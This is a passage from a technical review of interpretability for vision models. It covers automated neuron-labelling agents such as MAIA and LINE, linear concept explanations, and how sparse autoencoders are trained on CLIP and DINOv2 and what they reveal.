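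MAIA's developers evaluated it on a supervised ResNet, a DINO vision transformer and CLIP's image encoder by checking how well its descriptions predicted which new images would activate a neuron. The descriptions did better than MILAN's and were often about as good as those of human experts using the same tools. The developers also built synthetic neurons from an object detector, so they knew the correct description of each. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another was present. MAIA's main weaknesses were unreliable image tools and a tendency to look for evidence that confirmed its first hypothesis.

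Later agents have kept most of this design. SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), looks for the visual attributes that a model relies on. Its code can reuse results from earlier experiments, and it works with newer language models. Open models were difficult to use in such agents at first. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that three of them failed in MAIA because they wrote code that didn't run, lost track of images in long prompts, or accepted only one image at a time. Also in 2025, Camuñas, Li and colleagues presented OpenMAIA, a version that uses open-source models. *AnyBottle*'s compact instructions are also meant for models that people can run locally.

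### LINE: a simpler loop

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) keeps the repeated proposals but doesn't let the agent design experiments. It uses a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, without training either. It needs to run images through the model under study and read the neuron's activation, but it doesn't need the model's weights or the gradients that feature visualization uses to work out how to change each pixel.

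LINE starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names. Five are the classes whose photographs activate the neuron most, and the other five are random. LINE generates five pictures of each class and scores its name by the neuron's average activation on them. The language model then reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, which is scored the same way. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in a more general one, which LINE also scores. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

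Zaigrajew and colleagues give a full trace for neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places. "Pool table" led the initial scoreboard with 0.88, followed by "dumbbell" with 0.72 and "barbell" with 0.62. The language model first repeated "parallel bars", which was already listed, then tried "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. In the third round, it classed the leading concepts as exercise equipment and proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. None of the later proposals, which included "iron", "weighted axis" and two more repeats, scored nearly as high. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

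"Weightlifting" is better than anything on the original list, but it doesn't explain why pool tables activate the neuron. The neuron may respond to both weightlifting and pool tables, or to something that gyms and games rooms share. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can get stuck on the highest-scoring idea and miss a neuron's other meanings.

They tested LINE on CoSy, the benchmark for labelling methods. CoSy generates pictures of each label and calculates the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that one of these pictures activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. A label unrelated to the neuron should score about 0.5. They also used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to rate how well each label fits each photograph in a large collection, and correlated these ratings with the neuron's activations. The table gives averages for 100 neurons in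 each of two vision transformers. INVERT is an earlier method that picks a concept from a list by its AUC on labelled photographs.

| Method | ViT-B/16, AUC | DINOv3, AUC | ViT-B/16, correlation | DINOv3, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| LINE, initial scoreboard only | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| INVERT | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
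| DnD | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in how DnD's code crops images for vision transformers, so DnD's results here are unreliable. On four convolutional networks, where the bug doesn't apply, LINE scored between 0.93 and 0.97 and DnD between 0.77 and 0.85. CLIP-Dissect also beat DnD on all four, although crowd workers had strongly preferred DnD's labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame DnD's lower scores on its crops, which they think lead to vague labels such as "various perched creatures".

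LINE's lead on CoSy is partly due to its similarity to the benchmark. Both reward labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron, and both use Stable Diffusion XL. When LINE used a different generator, its AUC fell to 0.92 on ViT-B/16 and 0.91 on DINOv3, still far above the other methods. The second row of the table shows that choosing the best of the ten initial class names already gives most of LINE's advantage. The language model's proposals raise the AUC further but slightly lower the correlation on both transformers. Across all six networks, the final label came from the language model's proposals for about a quarter of the neurons.

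All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.03 means the label accounts for only about a thousandth of the variation in a neuron's activation. Low correlations are partly expected, since most photographs don't contain any given concept and SigLIP's ratings are imperfect. Still, a label can score 0.94 on CoSy and predict almost nothing about the neuron's activation across ordinary photographs.

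In both tests, LINE also labelled coordinates of the network's output vector rather than neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers. There is less reason to expect those coordinates to have individual meanings, so the results don't show how well LINE would label the thousands of feedforward neurons in a ViT.

A similar procedure also works on biological neurons, at least in simulation. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe what activates each of 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, without revising the descriptions afterwards. For 96% of the neurons, the best picture generated from the description, after adjustments to its position, size and angle, gave a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs. These predictions came from a computer model trained on recordings, and the pictures were not tested on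 monkeys.

### What testing costs and which errors it catches

Generating pictures makes these methods much slower than CLIP-Dissect. DnD takes about 39 seconds per neuron. LINE took 381 seconds per neuron on ViT-B/16 and 534 on DINOv3, and image generation took 88% of the time in tests on two ResNets. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that labeling 100 neurons with MAIA, using GPT-4o, cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for the eleventh layer of a ViT-B/16. These costs include rerunning MAIA on about 10 and 20 neurons, respectively, for which it gave no description the first time.

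The next table uses these rates to estimate the time needed to label all 36,864 feedforward neurons of a ViT-Base. Each time is for a single graphics processor, but the processor model varies, and CLIP-Dissect's rate comes from a ResNet-50.

| Method | Cost per neuron | Cost for a whole ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.06 seconds | about 36 minutes |
| DnD | 39 seconds | about 17 days |
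| LINE | 381 seconds | about 5 months |
| MAIA | $1.16 | about $43,000 |

A well-funded laboratory could afford any of these methods, especially since the work is easy to split between processors. For most researchers, it makes more sense to label a whole model cheaply and use the slower methods only for neurons that look important or suspicious.

The extra work these methods do guards against different mistakes. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, DnD can separate two concepts that always appear together in the probing set, if both are among its five candidates. MAIA can change one feature of an image at a time, which is the best way to separate such concepts, but this works only if it runs the right experiment and the editing tool makes the requested change. LINE can find labels that aren't on a predefined list. However, it only looks for concepts with high activations, so it doesn't favor "dog" over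 "St Bernard" for a neuron that responds to all dogs but slightly more to St Bernards.

All three methods that generate pictures depend on the generator. A correct label can score poorly because the generator draws it badly, which is a particular risk in fields such as medical imaging. A meaningless label can also score well. For one DINOv3 neuron, LINE's label "longhorned vehicle" had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect's "elk" and 0.78 for INVERT's "antelope". The generated pictures evidently contained something that activated the neuron, but the label gives a person little idea of what that is.

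Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried removing the labelled object from real photographs. When an editing model erased a volcano or a steam train, the matching neuron's activation fell almost to zero. The editing model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so a person still had to check the results.

### Describing a neuron as a sum of concepts

Better tests don't help much when a neuron responds to several concepts and the method returns only one label. DnD can return several of its candidates, and LINE can join its top three concepts with "and". Joining them raised LINE's average correlation across the six networks from 0.047 to 0.072, which suggests a single label leaves out some of what these neurons respond to.

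Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, make several meanings the normal form of an explanation. They argue that a neuron's highest activations account for only a small part of its effect on the network, and that the images behind its lower activations are often quite different. Their method approximates the activation of neuron *k* on image *x* as a weighted sum:

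$$\hat{a}_k(x) = \sum_i w_{k,i}\; p(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $p(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the image $x$ contains concept $c_i$. This probability can come from human labels or from SigLIP. The method fits the weights $w_{k,i}$ to the neuron's activations on many images and keeps most of the weights at zero so that the explanation is short enough to read.

The InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs might have this explanation, with made-up weights:

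$$\hat{a}(x) = 3.0\,p(\text{cat face}) + 2.5\,p(\text{car front}) + 1.0\,p(\text{cat leg})$$

If a photograph shows a cat behind a parked car, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0, the predicted activation is 2.7 + 2.0 = 4.7. A photograph of the car alone, with a probability of 0.8, gives 2.0. A single label would have to leave out either cats or cars, or use a vague phrase that covers both. The sum includes a label for each meaning and an estimate of how strongly the neuron responds to it. It also gives a predicted activation for every image, so researchers can test it on new photographs at all levels of activation, as in the test that gave LINE its low correlations.

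This makes polysemantic neurons easier to describe without replacing them with some other unit. The method should also take much less compute than LINE or MAIA because it generates no pictures. Its explanations let a reader predict the activation from what is in the photograph, but not the reverse. An activation of 2.4 could come from a cat's face or the front of a car, and the reader would have to look at other neurons to tell which from inside the network.

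## The case for replacing neurons: how a sparse autoencoder is trained on a vision transformer

When a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, other neurons can help show which of the two is in a photograph. If a second neuron that responds to cars and dogs is inactive, the photograph probably shows a cat. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this kind of comparison across a whole activation vector. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Each direction has its own latent, a number that gives the direction's strength in the vector.

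In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) object to Network Dissection and MILAN because one concept can span many neurons and one neuron can respond to many concepts. People who favour dictionaries argue that a better label for a neuron would still describe a mixture of concepts, so they separate the concepts first and label them afterwards.

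### What has to be true for this to work

The argument begins with superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that this forces neurons to respond to several features, so one label per neuron will leave things out. It doesn't follow that anyone can get the features back. That depends on four more premises:

1. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength.
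2. Only a few features are active at a time.
3. The directions are nearly perpendicular, so features interfere with each other only slightly.
4. The directions mean something to people.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts are directions. *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders* uses it as a working assumption, but some features don't seem to fit it. The angle of a curve, for example, varies around a circle, which takes up two dimensions, so a dictionary can only cover it with several latents, each for a range of angles. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite several studies of concepts that occupy more than one dimension or interact with each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, however, argues that sparse methods can still find the local structure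 of shapes like the circle.

Features interfere little with each other when their directions are nearly perpendicular and few are active at once. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but for a great many that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. An active feature therefore typically shifts the reading of any other by about 4% of the active feature's strength. When *k* other features are active at equal strength, the typical combined error is $\sqrt{k/768}$ of that strength, which is 0.29 for 64 features and 0.81, nearly as large as the signal, for 500. This is only a rough guide, because learned directions aren't random and a trained encoder can correct for some of the interference.

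Training doesn't enforce the premise about human meaning. It can push an SAE towards a sparse code, and a researcher can choose a large dictionary and check how close to perpendicular its directions are, but the process includes no human judgement of meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that these structural conditions may be necessary for a readable dictionary but are not sufficient. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) agree in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that researchers have to test the match with human concepts instead of assuming it.

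### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

For an activation vector *x* with *d* numbers, the SAE that Stevens and colleagues use computes *m* latents and then a reconstruction:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns *x* into the latents' activations *z*, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by its latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds the results to a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. There are more latents (*m*) than dimensions in *x* (*d*), and the ratio *m*/*d* is the expansion factor.

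A dictionary this large could reconstruct every vector perfectly with directions that mean nothing. Training therefore minimises two terms together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of nonzero latents, small, but L0 changes in whole steps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Stevens and colleagues therefore train with L1 and use L0 to choose between finished SAEs.

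*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also keeps every dictionary direction at length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, without making the code any sparser.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels. Researchers run images through the vision model, collect activation vectors from one place inside it, and train the SAE on those vectors without changing the vision model's weights.

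### Three features in two dimensions

A made-up example with three features and two neurons shows both how an SAE can work and how it can fail. Suppose the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, so each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. Each feature has this effect on the neurons when it is active at strength 1:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.71 | 0.71 |
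| Fur | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Water | 0.26 | −0.97 |

When the features appear one at a time, stripes activate both neurons most. A program that labels neurons by their top-activating images would call both "stripes", and fur and water would get no label.

Suppose an SAE has three latents whose encoder and decoder both use these directions, with no biases. An image with fur at strength 2 gives the activation vector (−1.93, 0.52). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. Only the fur latent is active, at the right strength, and the decoder reconstructs the vector exactly. The L1 penalty also helps training find these directions. A dictionary made of the two neuron axes, each with a positive and a negative direction, could reconstruct the same vector, but with a total activation of 1.93 + 0.52 = 2.45 instead of 2.

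The SAE makes a mistake when features are active together. With stripes at strength 2 and fur at strength 1, the vector is (0.45, 1.67), and its dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The SAE therefore outputs 1.5 for stripes and 0 for fur, which leaves a squared error of 0.75. If all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as for an image with none of them. No encoder could recover the features from that vector, which is why the approach depends on sparsity.

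The penalty can also favour the wrong code. In the image with stripes and fur, the true code has no error but a total activation of 3, so its loss is $3\lambda$. The code that misses the fur has a loss of $0.75 + 1.5\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.5, the wrong code has the lower loss.

Training can also merge concepts that people consider separate. Suppose horses and riders have perpendicular directions and always appear together, each at strength 1. Two latents give a total activation of 2, while a single latent halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with 1.41. A penalty on total activation would therefore favour one "horse and rider" latent over two separate ones. Klotz and colleagues call this feature composition and list two other common failures. In feature splitting, several latents share one concept, so that "striped belly" becomes one latent for stripes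 and another for the belly. In feature absorption, a general latent stops activating on some cases that specialised latents cover. A "dog" latent might stay at zero for beagles because the "beagle" latent already includes the dog direction.

### How the main variants enforce sparsity

SAE designs differ mostly in the rule for choosing which latents to keep. The table compares four designs on made-up values for two image patches and four latents. For TopK and BatchTopK, *K* is 2, and the two patches form the whole batch.

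| Rule | Clear sky | Street market |
|---|---|---|
| Values before the rule | 4.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0.4 |
| ReLU with L1, learned bias of −0.5 | 3.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 0 |
| TopK | 4.0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 3.0, 2.5, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 4.0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 0.5 | 4.0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 0 |

ReLU with an L1 penalty removes the weak latents but also shrinks the strong ones, because the penalty applies to every unit of activation. For one isolated feature of strength *s*, the loss is lowest when the code is $s - \lambda/2$ instead of *s*.

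TopK has no penalty. It keeps the *K* largest latents for each vector and sets the rest to zero, so the surviving values don't shrink and the researcher chooses L0 directly. But a patch of clear sky gets as many latents as a crowded market. In the table, TopK keeps a meaningless 0.3 for the sky and drops a strong 2.0 for the market. BatchTopK fixes this by keeping the largest values across a whole batch, so the number of latents can vary by vector but averages *K*. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty is on L0 itself, which has no usable slope, so training has to approximate one.

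Matryoshka SAEs add structure to the dictionary. They divide it into nested groups, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and then all of them, and train each group to reconstruct the vector without the latents outside it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \bigl\|x - \hat{x}_{1:m_i}\bigr\|_2^2 + \text{sparsity term}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents. The smallest group must reconstruct the input without specialised latents, so training encourages it to keep a "dog" latent that also activates on beagles. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* applies a hierarchical design to CLIP and argues that shrinking activations and fixing the number of active latents both limit how well an SAE can combine sparsity with good reconstruction.

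Matching pursuit replaces the one-step encoder with a loop. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the vector, subtracts that latent's contribution and repeats on the remainder. In the example with stripes at 2 and fur at 1, it first picks stripes at 1.5. The remainder has a dot product of 0.75 with fur, so it picks fur next. Two more steps bring the values to 1.88 and 0.94, and further steps bring them closer to the true strengths. The loop finds the fur that the ordinary encoder missed, but it is slower because the steps must run one after another.

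Training an SAE twice on the same data can give noticeably different dictionaries. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) is designed to make them more stable. In SAEs trained on CLIP's image and text embeddings together, most latents activate for only one of the two. This gives separate dictionaries for images and text, even though CLIP's training brings matching images and text together. *Learning multimodal dictionary decompositions with group-sparse autoencoders* addresses this problem.

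### From photographs to language models and back

Dictionary learning began with images. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs from a few elements at a time. The elements they found were short edges at various positions and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Joseph and colleagues trace SAEs to this work. Stevens and colleagues also point to Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, who in 2013 trained autoencoders on images with the rule that TopK SAEs use now, though neither they nor Olshausen and Field were trying to explain another network.

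That use became popular in 2023, when teams led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham trained SAEs on the activations of small language models and found many latents with a single clear meaning. Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas each did the same with CLIP's image encoder in 2024. A group led by Sukrut Rao did so independently at about the same time.

There was at least one earlier SAE on a vision model, although not on a transformer. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, trained one on the activations of a ResNet-50. They showed that several existing ways to find concepts are all forms of dictionary learning. Each approximates a table of activations *A*, with one row per image, as a table of strengths *U* times a dictionary *V*:

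$$A \approx U V^{T}$$

The methods differ in their restrictions. K-means clustering allows each image only one concept. Principal component analysis requires perpendicular directions but lets every concept be active at once. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both tables. An SAE computes *U* with a neural network and limits how many entries can be non-zero. Fel and colleagues used the SAE only for illustration, left it out of their numerical comparison, and preferred NMF for the rest of the paper. They also fitted their dictionaries to one ImageNet class at a time, such as rabbits, whereas later vision SAEs usually learn one dictionary for all classes. A few months later, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) reported directions in convolutional networks that were more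 meaningful than single neurons.

Fry trained his SAE on the CLS token in a late layer of a large CLIP transformer, using ImageNet. About 26 latents were active per image, and the reconstruction explained 86% of the variance in the activation vectors. For some latents, the images that activated them most strongly shared an abstract theme, such as animals eating other animals or the period of the First World War. But the great majority of the roughly 65,000 latents activated rarely and on unrelated images. Their encoder directions were so similar that they effectively represented a single feature.

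Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder with 163,840 latents on the 1,280-dimensional final output vector of an even larger CLIP model. About 105,000 of the latents never activated on any of the 1.4 million training images. To check the rest, he raised a latent's activation and used an image generator to turn the resulting CLIP vector into a picture. A person checked 200 randomly chosen latents and judged that 88% of the pictures clearly showed the intended change. In the same check on labels written by Gemini, Google's language model, the person rated 63% good or great. These figures are encouraging, but they rest on one person's judgement.

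### Choices on a vision transformer

Joseph and colleagues trained their SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32, which has 49 patch tokens and a CLS token, so each image gives 50 vectors of 768 numbers at every layer. They used an expansion factor of 64, which gives each SAE 768 × 64 = 49,152 latents. Its encoder and decoder together have about 75 million weights. SAEs for all 12 layers would have about 900 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the transformer itself.

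Joseph and colleagues trained general-purpose SAEs on a single pass through ImageNet, in batches of 4,096 samples. They trained an L1 version and TopK versions that kept 64, 128 or 256 latents. Large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, which never activate. ReLU passes no gradient to a latent at zero, so a dead latent cannot recover. To prevent this, the team added a loss called ghost grads, which gives dead latents a training signal. They also initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction.

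For the L1 version, the weight of the penalty makes an enormous difference. These results are for the output of the feedforward network in the fourth layer:

| $\lambda$ | Variance explained | Active latents per token | Active latents on the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 78% | 417 | 7 |
| 0.00008 | 82% | 573 | 9 |
| 0.00005 | 89% | 973 | 16 |
| 0.00001 | 98% | 1,978 | 629 |

In the last two rows, the SAE has more active latents than the original vector has dimensions, so it is hard to call the code sparse. The TopK version with 64 latents explained between 68% and 83% of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer. The paper reports that replacing the residual stream with these reconstructions did not increase CLIP's classification loss. This is limited evidence that the reconstructions are faithful, because CLIP's original loss in this test was 6.76, already close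 to the 6.91 it would get by guessing evenly among 1,000 classes.

The CLS column shows why the choice of token matters. CLS tokens start out the same for every image, so there is probably little to reconstruct in early layers, and Joseph and colleagues found that their codes become richer only around layers 6 and 7. Patch tokens typically had 300 to 700 active latents, with more near the centre of the image. SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small language model, had only 20 to 50. The comparison is loose because L0 depends on how strongly each team penalised activation. Still, by the rough calculation above, several hundred active features in 768 dimensions should interfere seriously, so the sparsity assumption looks weaker for image patches than for words.

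An SAE trained on the CLS token learns features of the whole image, so it can't show where in the image a feature appears. Patch tokens give each feature a location, which is partly why Stevens and colleagues use them. They also subtract the average vector and scale every vector to length one, which keeps a few long vectors from dominating the reconstruction loss. Researchers who train on patches but need one number per image can take the highest activation across the patches, as Chiaburu and colleagues do.

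The choice of layer affects how abstract the features are. Fry chose a late layer to get abstract concepts, while Joseph and colleagues trained on every layer and later used the latents to steer CLIP's output. Most teams train on activations from the residual stream, whose coordinates have no particular reason to be meaningful, so showing that a dictionary is easier to interpret than those coordinates is fairly weak evidence of its quality.

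An SAE can't learn a feature that never appears in its training images. ImageNet is convenient, but 118 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and it covers much less than CLIP's own training images. Joseph and colleagues trained extra SAEs on photographs of celebrities and on birds against land or water, so that more latents would suit tasks involving those images. When Daujotas later moved from ImageNet to a more varied set of 5 million internet images, the share of variance explained fell from 88% to 65%, although he also changed the CLIP model and halved the expansion factor. The scores on ImageNet may be high partly because it covers so little of CLIP's range.

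There is no agreed way to choose the expansion factor. Stevens and colleagues used a factor of 32, or 24,576 latents, for a CLIP model of the same width as Joseph's. Fry cut his factor from 64 to 16 and still got mostly near-identical latents, and one image activated 6,458 of them at once. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contained better statistical matches for human concepts, but that the matched latents responded less reliably to changes to the concept in an image. They recommend moderate sizes. Joseph's factor of 64 gives 16 times as many latents as the same layer has neurons, so replacing neurons with latents leaves far more units to label.

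*Sparse CLIP* builds sparsity into CLIP's training instead of learning a separate dictionary. Training CLIP this way could produce models that are easier to interpret, but it doesn't help anyone understand a CLIP model that is already in use. The paper argues that SAEs added after training often make the model perform worse and lose the connection between images and text.

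## What sparse autoencoders have found in CLIP and DINO

The case for dictionaries depends on what their latents respond to. Fry and Daujotas relied mostly on striking examples and small samples. Later studies of CLIP and DINO still show selected examples, but several also measure every latent in a dictionary.

### Similar images for the same latent

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, score each latent by how alike its activating images are. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images *n* and *m*. The method then rescales the activations of latent *k* so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation for image *n*, the monosemanticity score is

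$$\mathrm{MS}^k = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}$$

This score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images in a pair activate the latent. The paper's equation divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but then a latent that activates on only a few images could never score near 1, and some of these latents do.

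In a made-up example, two photographs show koalas, one shows a bus and one shows a bowl of soup. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. A latent with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the koalas, 0.1 on the bus and 0 on the soup scores 0.73. With activations of 1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0 instead, it scores 0.32.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement by showing crowd workers the 16 top-activating images for each of two units and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority of three workers agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was barely better than chance (56%) when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% for the largest differences.

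They trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14's CLS token at four layers and on its final output, with about 20 active latents per image. These are the average scores for all latents in the Matryoshka version, by expansion factor:

| Position in CLIP | Original coordinates | ×1 | ×4 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Layer 17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
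| Layer 22 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Layer 23 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Final output | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The ×1 column is the most informative because those SAEs have exactly as many latents as the original vector has coordinates. About 90% of the latents at the final output still score higher than the original coordinates, so sparsity must account for much of the improvement. However, greater sparsity also reduces the variance explained. In one comparison, allowing a single active latent gave an average score of 0.37 but explained only 31% of the variance, while allowing 50 gave 0.07 and explained 75%.

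The paper's main comparison uses only the best latent in each SAE, which scores between 0.82 and 0.86 at ×1 and reaches 1.00 at ×64. The averages are better evidence, because a dictionary with 65,536 latents has many chances to include one that scores well. These averages are much lower, and most latents score far below 0.9, the score for a latent whose images are sixteen close-ups of a koala.

The original units are also a weak baseline in this comparison. Pach and colleagues call them neurons, but they are coordinates of the residual stream and of CLIP's output. Their values are rarely near their minimum, so nearly every pair of images gets some weight and the score stays close to the dataset's average similarity. If a CLIP model rather than DINOv2 is used to measure image similarity, the coordinates average 0.48 and the ×4 latents at the final output average 0.62.

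Two smaller tests measured how the latents relate to each other. In one dictionary of about 12,000 latents, only 16,000 of 75 million pairs shared any of their 16 top-activating images. Pach and colleagues take this as a sign that the latents represent different concepts, but random sets of 16 images from ImageNet's 1.2 million would overlap about as often. The other test trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with group sizes copied from the levels of biological classification. Latents in later groups tended to respond to more closely related species, although the difference was small and the second group did not follow this trend.

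### Changing what a language model describes

LLaVA is a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after layer 22 of the encoder, fixed one latent's activation at a chosen value on every token, and passed the decoded vectors to the language model. They gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil latent, the poem included attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. Setting the knife and laptop latents to negative values made LLaVA omit those objects from its descriptions, but it still mentioned strawberries and a pencil holder.

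A larger test supports these selected examples. With the white image as input, the researchers steered 1,000 latents one at a time and asked LLaVA for a single word. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between each word and the latent's top-activating images. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, ImageNet photographs had a similarity of 0.185 to random class names and 0.283 to the correct ones, so steering moved the answers from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way between these two values. Steering ten latents on 1,000 ordinary photographs gave nearly the same result.

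The 1,000 latents were the first in the dictionary rather than a random sample. In a Matryoshka SAE, these belong to the smallest group, so they may have unusually large effects. The test also didn't compare these latents with other directions of the same strength.

### Where a latent is active

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), Lim, Choi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder called PatchSAE, with 49,152 latents, on all the tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16 after the eleventh of its twelve layers. To show where a latent is active in an image, they multiplied each patch by the latent's activation there, which leaves the relevant parts visible and darkens the rest.

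One latent highlights the hen in two pictures of different styles, while other latents highlight the colour yellow in one picture and a net in the other. Another latent responds to the written word "milk". Lim and colleagues hand-picked these examples, but they also plotted how often and how strongly every latent activates. Many latents that activated rarely, weakly and on many different classes were uninterpretable. They found more interpretable latents among those that activated often and strongly, though they judged this by browsing rather than counting.

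A map of where a latent is active can also be misleading. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found what they call "Elsewhere" latents. In a photograph of a rabbit, one of these is active on patches all around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. It stops activating when the rabbit is removed from the picture, so it isn't simply a background detector. The researchers covered random parts of each image thousands of times, measured how the latent's activation changed, and found that the animal affected it most.

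This probably happens because attention carries information from the rabbit's patches to the others. The three examples, a rabbit, a fox and a cat, don't show how common such latents are, but Fel and colleagues report finding them near the top of the importance ranking for a wide range of ImageNet classes. These latents are a problem for labelling methods that crop images to the active region. For the rabbit latent, such a method would remove the rabbit and might return "grass".

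### Which latents a task uses

*Into the Rabbit Hull* also measures how much each latent contributes to a task. DINOv2 has no classifier of its own, so researchers usually train a simple linear layer on top of it for each task. If $\bar z_j$ is the average activation of latent *j*, $d_j$ is its direction and $w_o$ is the vector of weights for output *o*, the latent's importance is

$$I_{j,o} = \bar z_j\,(d_j\cdot w_o)$$

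Because the layer is linear, the latents' contributions add up to the average output, apart from a constant and the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE explains more than 88% of the variance with eight active latents per token. Joseph and colleagues' L1-trained SAEs for CLIP typically used hundreds per patch token, though the models and sparsity rules differ.

Fel and colleagues applied this measure to the whole dictionary. Image classification used many latents spread across it, while segmentation and depth estimation used fewer. The 50 most important latents for segmentation were all active along the edges of objects. For depth, the researchers altered images in five ways, such as blurring shadows or warping perspective, and recorded how the 100 most important latents reacted. Most of these latents fell into three overlapping groups, which depended on perspective lines, shadows, or changes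 between sharp and blurry texture. DINOv2 had learned these cues without any information about depth.

They also counted which tokens each latent is active on. This version of DINOv2 has four registers, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. Hundreds of latents are active only on the registers, but just one is active only on the CLS token. The count covers the whole dictionary, but they inspected only selected latents to interpret what they represent. Those latents seem to respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

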